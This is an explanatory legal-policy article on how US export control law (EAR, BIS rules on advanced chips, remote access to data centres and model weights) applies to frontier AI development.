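# Export controls on frontier AI development and the exclusions for research and publication

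## How export control law works and which parts of AI development it can reach

Export control law determines which goods, software and knowledge need government permission to leave the country or reach a foreign national. In the United States, civilian products that also have military uses, from machine tools and toxins to encryption software, fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules. They came to cover artificial intelligence mainly through hardware, and BIS has tightened the controls on advanced chips in steps since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest step by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models,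 the most capable AI models of the day.

The regulations rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule from November, sets out the powers BIS draws from ECRA. BIS may regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, and it may keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. It may also change its rules without first inviting public comment, so a change can take effect on the day it is published. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) did so on 19 November 2026, with the comment period to follow. BIS does not always write its own rules, and in its press release BIS (2026) described this one as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security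 Council. In recent texts, BIS uses the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

### What an exporter has to find out

An exporter first asks whether the EAR apply, and then whether the transfer needs a licence. *Part 734* of the EAR, which sets out their scope, covers nearly every item in the United States and nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world. An item that is "subject to the EAR" is within BIS's jurisdiction, but it can still be exported without a licence if no licence requirement applies.

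Whether it can do so depends on five facts, which BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide for exporters, presents as questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last question concerns recipients who also support a weapons programme, for instance by financing it or handling its freight.

The exporter first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that starts with its category number and group letter. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 means electronics and A means equipment and components. An entry beginning 4E covers technology for computers. Each entry also has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability.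 The exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a grid of destinations against reasons, where an X means that the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. For some entries, including advanced chips, the regulations list the destinations in their text instead.

Items that no entry on the control list describes fall into a residual class, EAR99, but remain subject to the EAR. An EAR99 item does not need a licence based on its classification alone, but it may need one if the destination is embargoed, the recipient is barred or the use is forbidden. The class matters for AI because much of what a model developer makes has no entry on the list.

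The chip rules rely heavily on Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, to define restricted destinations. The group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the rules list it separately. The controls on advanced chips also depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS treats a Frankfurt firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing as a Chinese customer and requires a licence for chips bound for it.

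BIS also lists some recipients by name on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other bodies to which exports need a licence. A September 2025 rule would extend the same licence requirement to any company at least half owned by listed entities, but BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

End-use controls address the fourth question, about use, by requiring a licence because of what the recipient will do with an item. They usually depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's *Part 772*, which defines the terms used in the EAR, defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, such as when a seller deliberately doesn't ask how an item will be used.

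A licence is BIS's permission for a regulated transfer. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that an exporter may use without applying if the transfer meets the stated conditions. For transfers that no exception covers, BIS publishes its review policy, so applicants know in advance whether it will decide case by case or start from a presumption of approval or denial.

Foreign-made goods can also be subject to the EAR, either because of their US content or under the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad is covered if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the most heavily sanctioned countries. For some items, any controlled US content is enough. The foreign direct product rule matters more for AI chips. Even if an advanced chip made abroad contains no American parts,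 the rule covers it if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. This version of the rule applies to destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on AI exports.

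### Goods, software and knowledge

The EAR divide all items into commodities, software and technology. Software is one or more programs, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out directly or after conversion. Technology is information, in any form including speech, that is necessary for the development, production, use, operation or repair of an item. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software or technology. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing.

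The EAR do not control all technical knowledge. Information that does not meet their definition of technology is not subject to them at all. Where the control list covers technology, it generally covers only what is "required" for the listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or above. Production methods A, B and C together reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are required technology, even though the product cannot be built without A, B and C. The EAR separately exclude published material and the results of fundamental research.

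Under the EAR's deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Release means a conversation or written exchange, or an inspection that actually reveals the technology or code. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine executes. Handing over a password is treated like handing over the file if the giver knows that it will lead to a release without the necessary authorisation.

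A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a person with protected status under immigration law, such as a refugee. Foreign governments and companies not organised to do business in the United States also count. An export to an individual is treated as going to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese engineer on a work visa is therefore an export to China. It is not an export if the engineer has a green card, and it is an export to Canada if she has since become a Canadian citizen.

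### Letters to single companies, and the separate rules for arms

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which specifies the transfers that now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public rulemaking. BIS's power to send these letters depends on particular grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces the power to ECRA's provisions on weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second ground, an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China or Russia.

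These letters usually go to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment and concern particular customers in China. The government does not publish them, but it has often followed them with a broader public rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to restrict access to an AI model for the first time, in a letter to the developer Anthropic.

The State Department administers a separate regime for weapons and military services, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An item that is exclusively under the ITAR is outside the EAR. The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about sharing knowledge and providing help. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, performing a defence service for a foreign person is itself an export, whereas the EAR restrict what US persons do, as distinct from what they send, only in narrow fields such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Boston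 College's *Key Definitions*, a university compliance glossary, explains that a release under the ITAR also counts as an export to every country of which the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship. A model built for a weapon could fall under the ITAR, while an ordinary commercial model would fall under the EAR.

### The parts of frontier model development

A frontier developer buys or rents chips and writes code to train a model on them. The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer runs for customers. Export control law has no single category for this activity, so whether the law applies has to be worked out separately for each part.

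Export controls apply straightforwardly to chips, which are physical goods with an entry on the control list. Shipping one abroad is an export in the ordinary sense.

Rented computing power is harder to control because the customer never receives a chip. It sends code and data to somebody else's data centre and gets results back. Mayer Brown cite three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has relied on to argue that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The November 2026 rule reaches rented computing through the hardware, by requiring a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to firms headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Legally, this is an end-use control on a commodity, and the rental itself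 is still not an item.

Training code is software, and showing its source code to a foreign colleague is a release. The code is classified as EAR99 unless an entry on the Commerce Control List describes it.

Know-how, such as the recipe for a training run or the reasons an earlier run failed, counts as technology if it is necessary to develop or use an item. Whether it needs a licence depends largely on which item. Knowledge of how to design or make a 3A090 chip has its own listing, under 3E001. Training methods are in a different position. Export control law has applied to AI almost entirely through rules about the chip market, as Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

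Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they are hard to describe as instructions. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule put certain weights on the control list as technology, under ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced the rule and deleted the entry in November 2026. Without an entry, weights are EAR99 at most. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. The definition leaves room for argument, since technology must be necessary for the development, production or use of some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models are necessary. If weights were legally neither software nor technology, it would be hard to bring them under the EAR at all.

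Access to the running model resembles rented computing because the user sends a question over a network and gets an answer, while the weights and code stay on the developer's servers. On the traditional view, the only thing that might have been exported is the answer. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that authority, although the June letter was based on the assumption that BIS already had it.

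Whether a model's output counts as technology depends on its content. A poem does not count, but a working method for producing a controlled chip may well, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Sending that method to a user abroad would then be an export. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The deemed export rule mainly affects staff, although staff are not items. A licence requirement on weights would first affect the developer's own researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and would hardly affect customers, who never see the weights.

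Training a model in the United States is therefore not in itself an export. Suppose a US company buys chips in the United States, has a team of citizens and permanent residents write the code, runs the training in Texas and keeps the weights there. Everything in the building is subject to the EAR, but nothing has left the country and no foreign person has received anything. BIS's definition of an export expressly excludes passing technology or software between two people in the United States who are not foreign persons. The size of the model does not change this, and neither would an is-informed letter of the usual kind, which requires a licence only for exports, reexports and transfers abroad.

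The position changes once a foreign national joins the team or the company copies the weights to a data centre overseas. However, storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the company protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. This helps with backups, but it does little for a company that wants to train or serve its model from abroad, because a model has to be decrypted before it can run.

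## Computing power for training: chips sold and chips rented

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. A developer can buy the chips or rent time on someone else's. US export law has covered sales of these chips to China since October 2022, but it mostly did not cover renting until 19 November 2026.

### The control on advanced chips

In October 2022, BIS created entry 3A090 for certain chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The first version of 3A090 covered chips that reached a set processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for AI training, responded with the A800 and H800, which had the computing speed of its best products but slower links to other chips. A year later, BIS dropped the condition about links in *Implementation of Additional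 Export Controls* (2023), and both chips then needed a licence.

The entry now depends on total processing performance (TPP), which its technical notes define by a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Advertised speeds already include this 2, so anyone working from a data sheet can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the size in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. Many AI chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit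 length gives them the same score for both. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, its leading chip of 2023, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the most powerful version. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros, and the technical notes exclude it. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP (989.5 × 16).

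A chip can fall under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, with either a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of at least 5.92 (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered if it is no larger than about 270 square millimetres. Without the second test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful processor into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and a customer could wire them together.

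BIS can also require a licence for chips below these thresholds by sending the seller a letter. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under the thresholds.

The licence requirement first applied to China and soon after to Macau. In 2023 BIS extended it to most of Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which list countries of concern for national security and missile technology. The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied it worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restores the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds five countries.

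The separate requirement based on a buyer's headquarters dates from 17 November 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider in a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. BIS replied a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had applied throughout.

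A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. To prevent this, BIS requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption does not apply if the designer has BIS's approval, and the manufacturer can overcome it in several ways. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

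### Sales to China since January 2026

For years BIS reviewed applications to send 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this for some chips on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can fetch data from its memory, and it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model.

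BIS names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. By the manufacturers' published figures, the MI325X is within half a per cent of the TPP limit, while Nvidia's next generation, the B200, far exceeds both limits.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes |
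| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users. Total shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

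An independent laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must list the remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. BIS was therefore already regulating rented computing in January, but only as a condition of a licence to sell.

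The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, so a seller who wants a case-by-case decision has to send a Taiwan-made chip through the United States on its way to Shanghai. It also kept the presumption for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Under the January policy, a Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s at its data centre in Shanghai than at its data centre in Frankfurt, even though US officials would presumably find the chips easier to inspect in Frankfurt. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

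### When training becomes a controlled use

The chip rules described so far depend on the chip and its recipient, but the EAR can also require a licence because of what the recipient will do. Training an AI model can be a controlled end use because of the machine used or the purpose of the finished model, but it is not one in itself.

The supercomputer control, which BIS introduced in October 2022, depends on the machine that the exported items are for. An exporter needs a licence for a range of chips and other items, including some less powerful than those in 3A090, if it knows that they are for a supercomputer in a D:5 country or Macau. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. A large training cluster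 in China can therefore qualify as a supercomputer, whatever it is used for.

The purpose of the model matters under older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS explained how these apply to AI in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement did not create a new control. It warned that existing ones might require a licence in three situations involving parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau:

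- A company exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for such a party.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them to train models for such a party.
- A US person provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

In all three, the licence requirement applies only if the supplier also knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier meets this condition if it knows that a Chinese customer is training a language model for a Chinese military intelligence unit, but not if it knows only that the customer wants to train one. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so BIS published a list of warning signs on the same day. One is a buyer that can't confirm its data centre has enough power and cooling to run the chips.

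The limits on US persons are unusual because they apply even when nothing subject to the EAR changes hands. US persons need a licence to perform any contract, service or employment that they know may assist a listed end use, such as a missile programme, or a listed end user, such as a foreign military-intelligence body. "US person" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer in California on a work visa therefore counts as a US person when she advises an overseas client, even though she counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled source code.

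Under this control, an American engineer does not need a licence to help a commercial laboratory in Beijing diagnose crashes in its training runs, as long as she has no reason to think the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons and she passes on no controlled technology. BIS does restrict US persons from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, whether or not the work is linked to weapons or intelligence, but it has not written a similar restriction for model training.

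A purpose test is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. When training starts, the customer may not know who will use the model two years later, and the company renting out the chips is even less likely to know. The May 2025 statement was useful as a warning, but a careful cloud provider with ordinary Chinese customers could read it and continue serving them.

### Why renting was not an export

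Cloud providers could continue renting out computing power because BIS had long treated it as a service. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. Uploading controlled data to a foreign server may be an export, but the exporter is then the customer rather than the provider.

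BIS built on its 2009 position in two later opinions. In 2011 it concluded that a provider whose foreign employees might see customers' controlled data did not need deemed export licences for them, because the provider was not the exporter of the data. In 2014 it reaffirmed the 2009 position and dealt with software that customers use over a network. Under these opinions, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), there is no export if foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

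This was reasonable when the usual worry was that a foreign customer might obtain a sensitive program. It fits AI training less well, because a developer mainly needs a chip's computing power. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia can train much the same model as one that buys them, though it gives up some control over the hardware and risks losing access if the provider ends the contract.

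Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried in Macau Daily Times, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diverting chips to China without a licence is an ordinary export violation, whereas renting them out from Malaysia was not an export on the traditional view.

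The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would let BIS regulate remote access under ECRA, as it already can exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require a licence for renting chips, regardless of who owned them or when they were installed.

The bill matters most for data centres inside the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips in the United States, installs them in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese developer, no chip leaves the country. Controls on shipping chips don't apply because there is no export, reexport or foreign transfer. The limits on US persons still apply, but only if the provider knows of a link to weapons or military intelligence. BIS's November 2026 rule doesn't close this gap, because it covers the movement and use of chips abroad.

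### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", because these companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. Applications are reviewed case by case.

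When a Japanese company wants to buy H200s for a data centre in Osaka, the seller must now consider the buyer's own customers as well as the buyer. Until November, because Japan is not a restricted destination, the seller had to check mainly that the buyer was not on a restricted list, was not Chinese-owned and was not planning a forbidden use. The control covers chips and computers in 3A090 and 4A090, except for separately sold high-bandwidth memory, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the control has no minimum US content. It still applies to a US chip after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server.

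"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. Only the computing power that the data centre provides to restricted customers counts, so a very large facility with one small Chinese customer can remain below the threshold. BIS counts data centres together if they are on a network and share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The Osaka operator cannot avoid the threshold by moving half of a Chinese customer's chips to Tokyo if the two sites work as a unit. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing power separate from the rest.

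How to treat many small customers is less clear. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to "an entity" in its description of the control. An operator with ten Chinese customers, each using a tenth of the threshold, needs to know whether to add their usage together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS aggregates computing power as key issues for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

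The headquarters test is the same as for chip sales, so a Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Singapore, or even in California, counts as a restricted customer. Users' nationality does not matter, so a Japanese car maker with Chinese engineers is not restricted. BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. The control also covers indirect access, such as when a reseller rents from the Osaka operator and then supplies a firm in Beijing.

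An operator might buy chips for local customers and take on Chinese customers a year later. BIS can regulate this because the EAR treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. If the Osaka operator begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence for that change, even though the chips stay in the same building. The same applies to a later owner who took no part in the original sale.

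Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule have had no change of use. BIS gives them 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chips, which fits the limits of BIS's authority, since the old chips are already in place and the rental is not an export. It is still serious for an operator that needs new chips every year or two.

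BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese video platform can rent any number of chips abroad to rank videos. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the data centre may have to rely on the customer to say what it is running.

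BIS's summary of the rule includes no corresponding exemption for academic research. A Chinese university is an entity headquartered in China, so a data centre would need a licence to supply it above the threshold, even for work it intended to publish. The fundamental research exclusion does not apply, because it covers technology and software, while section 744.24 controls the hardware. Few university groups rent enough computing power to exceed the threshold, though a national research institute might.

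The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt. The exemption depends on monthly reports to the government (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

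### The dispute over earlier data centres

It is now disputed whether data centres broke the law by renting to Chinese companies before November. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of these earlier deployments as "significant but contestable".

The disagreement is about what the headquarters requirement of November 2023 covers. The requirement clearly applies to a Chinese cloud provider buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. It is much less clear whether it applies to a Malaysian provider that buys the chips, keeps them and rents them to a Chinese company. One could argue that such chips were "for" the Chinese company, especially if the provider bought them to fulfil a single large contract.

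The advisory opinions weigh against that reading. Wiley states that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. BIS's description of the new control as an extension also suggests that the requirement did not already apply, since there would then have been little need to extend it. The argument for liability is stronger where the Chinese customer controlled the purchase or the provider was a front for the customer, but such a case would depend on who really received the chips rather than on treating rental as an export.

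BIS had already touched on the problem in May 2026, when it told "bona fide operators of data centers" that they did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of its new guidance, "until further notice". These activities resemble those covered by a general prohibition in the EAR on dealing with an item after learning that someone exported it illegally. Without the assurance, an operator that discovered a missing licence might have had to switch off its servers. Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long the assurance would last.

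Civil penalties under ECRA can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a large cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An operator that applies for a licence by February must decide how much to tell BIS about its earlier activities.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s are enough to pass 12,000,000 TPP, and they would fill about 95 standard eight-chip servers. It takes 334 of the newer B200s to pass the same threshold.

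One way to judge this number is to ask how long such a cluster would need for a frontier training run. A common benchmark is 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control the weights of closed models. Developers do much of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold has to be divided by 16:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

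No cluster sustains its theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, the rate falls to 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would take more than five years. To finish in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

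The control therefore begins far below the scale of a frontier training run. A supplier would need a licence to rent a Chinese company enough chips for such a run from one data centre or a linked group of them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster's TPP was nearly three times the threshold, but a cluster of 758 chips could have supplied the same chip-hours in about five months.

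A low threshold makes more sense given BIS's stated aim, which includes running advanced models as well as training them. Several hundred H100s are enough to serve a model to many users, fine-tune an existing model, or run the many small experiments that precede a large training run. Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below the threshold but gets more than 200 times as much computing as one that exceeds it by renting 800 for a week.

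A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. This would work poorly for a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the sites were networked closely enough to work as one, they might count as linked. The approach would work better for tasks that divide easily, such as answering users' questions, generating synthetic training data or testing many small models at once. Each provider would see an ordinary, medium-sized customer, and the threshold itself would not require it to find out whether the customer was also renting from other providers.

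## Model weights as a controlled item

Controls on chips make it harder for a foreign developer to train its own model, but they don't stop it from using a copy of someone else's. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has that file can use the model without paying to train it. BIS has added weights to the control list once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and has since removed them.

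### Technology, software or neither

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and it isn't obvious where weights belong.

One argument for classifying model weights as technology under the EAR is that they are necessary to operate the program that runs the model. That program is an item under the EAR, and technology includes information necessary to operate an item. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contains the AI Diffusion Rule, explains that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs. The EAR also list formulae and tables among the forms that technology can take, and a weights file is in effect a very large table.

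One could object that weights are part of the product rather than information about it. The manual for a machine tool is technology, but the tool's cutting head is not, even though the tool can't work without it. A model uses its weights to compute its outputs, so they look more like the cutting head.

Weights resemble software because they determine what the computer calculates. But the EAR define a program as a sequence of instructions, and weights contain no instructions. A separate, fairly short program specifies which multiplications to do and in what order, and the weights supply the numbers. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store the order of operations and the weights together. Such a file fits the definition of software much better, so whether weights legally count as software could depend on the format in which a company saves its model.

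In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS described AI models as software programs but listed their weights in group E, which is for technology. The rule's procedure for asking BIS whether a model is exempt also uses the word "technology". The operative text is reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

Whether model weights are classified as technology or software makes little difference when they are transferred abroad. According to Wiley, BIS has long treated sending source code or object code out of the country, or making software available for download abroad, as an export. The classification matters inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

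| If weights are | Sending them abroad | Giving a copy to a foreign colleague in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Export to the colleague's country |
| Source code | Export | Export to the colleague's country |
| Object code | Export | Not an export |
| None of these | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Like object code, weights are unreadable, although no compiler produces them. If they count as object code, giving a full copy to a Chinese researcher on a work visa in San Francisco is not an export. She would export them only if she sent or took them abroad. If they count as technology, giving her the file is an export to China. It is less clear whether letting her look at the file is also an export, because an inspection is a release only if it reveals the technology, and few people could learn anything from a screen of numbers.

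If weights were neither technology nor software, BIS could probably still bring them under the EAR by amending its own definitions. ECRA defines technology with the word "includes", which suggests that Congress did not mean the definition to be exhaustive.

A licence requirement might also raise a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

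### What the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule was meant to determine where in the world companies could build the largest AI clusters and store the most capable models.

For chips, BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy advanced chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its strict controls on D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

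Data centre operators that BIS had approved in advance could exceed the quotas if they met security conditions. By 2027, an operator approved for one country could have had the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there. American companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

BIS created entry 4E091, which covered the parameters of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training. It reasoned that a foreign government could reverse-engineer a model's architecture but could not produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. A recipient of the weights could also remove a model's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user. Because weights are easy to copy, a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model could do.

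### Counting to 10^26

The entry's technical notes explain how to count operations. Training on one piece of data involves a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. In a simple network with N weights, the forward pass takes N multiply-accumulates, or 2N operations. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

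operations = 6 × N × D

A language model's data comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By this formula, a model with 400 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^26

BIS counted the initial training run and later training such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. It also tried to stop developers from avoiding the threshold through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

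Suppose a company trained a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations and used it to generate half of the training data for a second model, which took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Neither training run reached the threshold, but the first model's operations were added to the second's, so the second model counted as at least 1.1 × 10^26 and was controlled. If the company used several unpublished models to generate the data, it had to add the training operations of only the largest.

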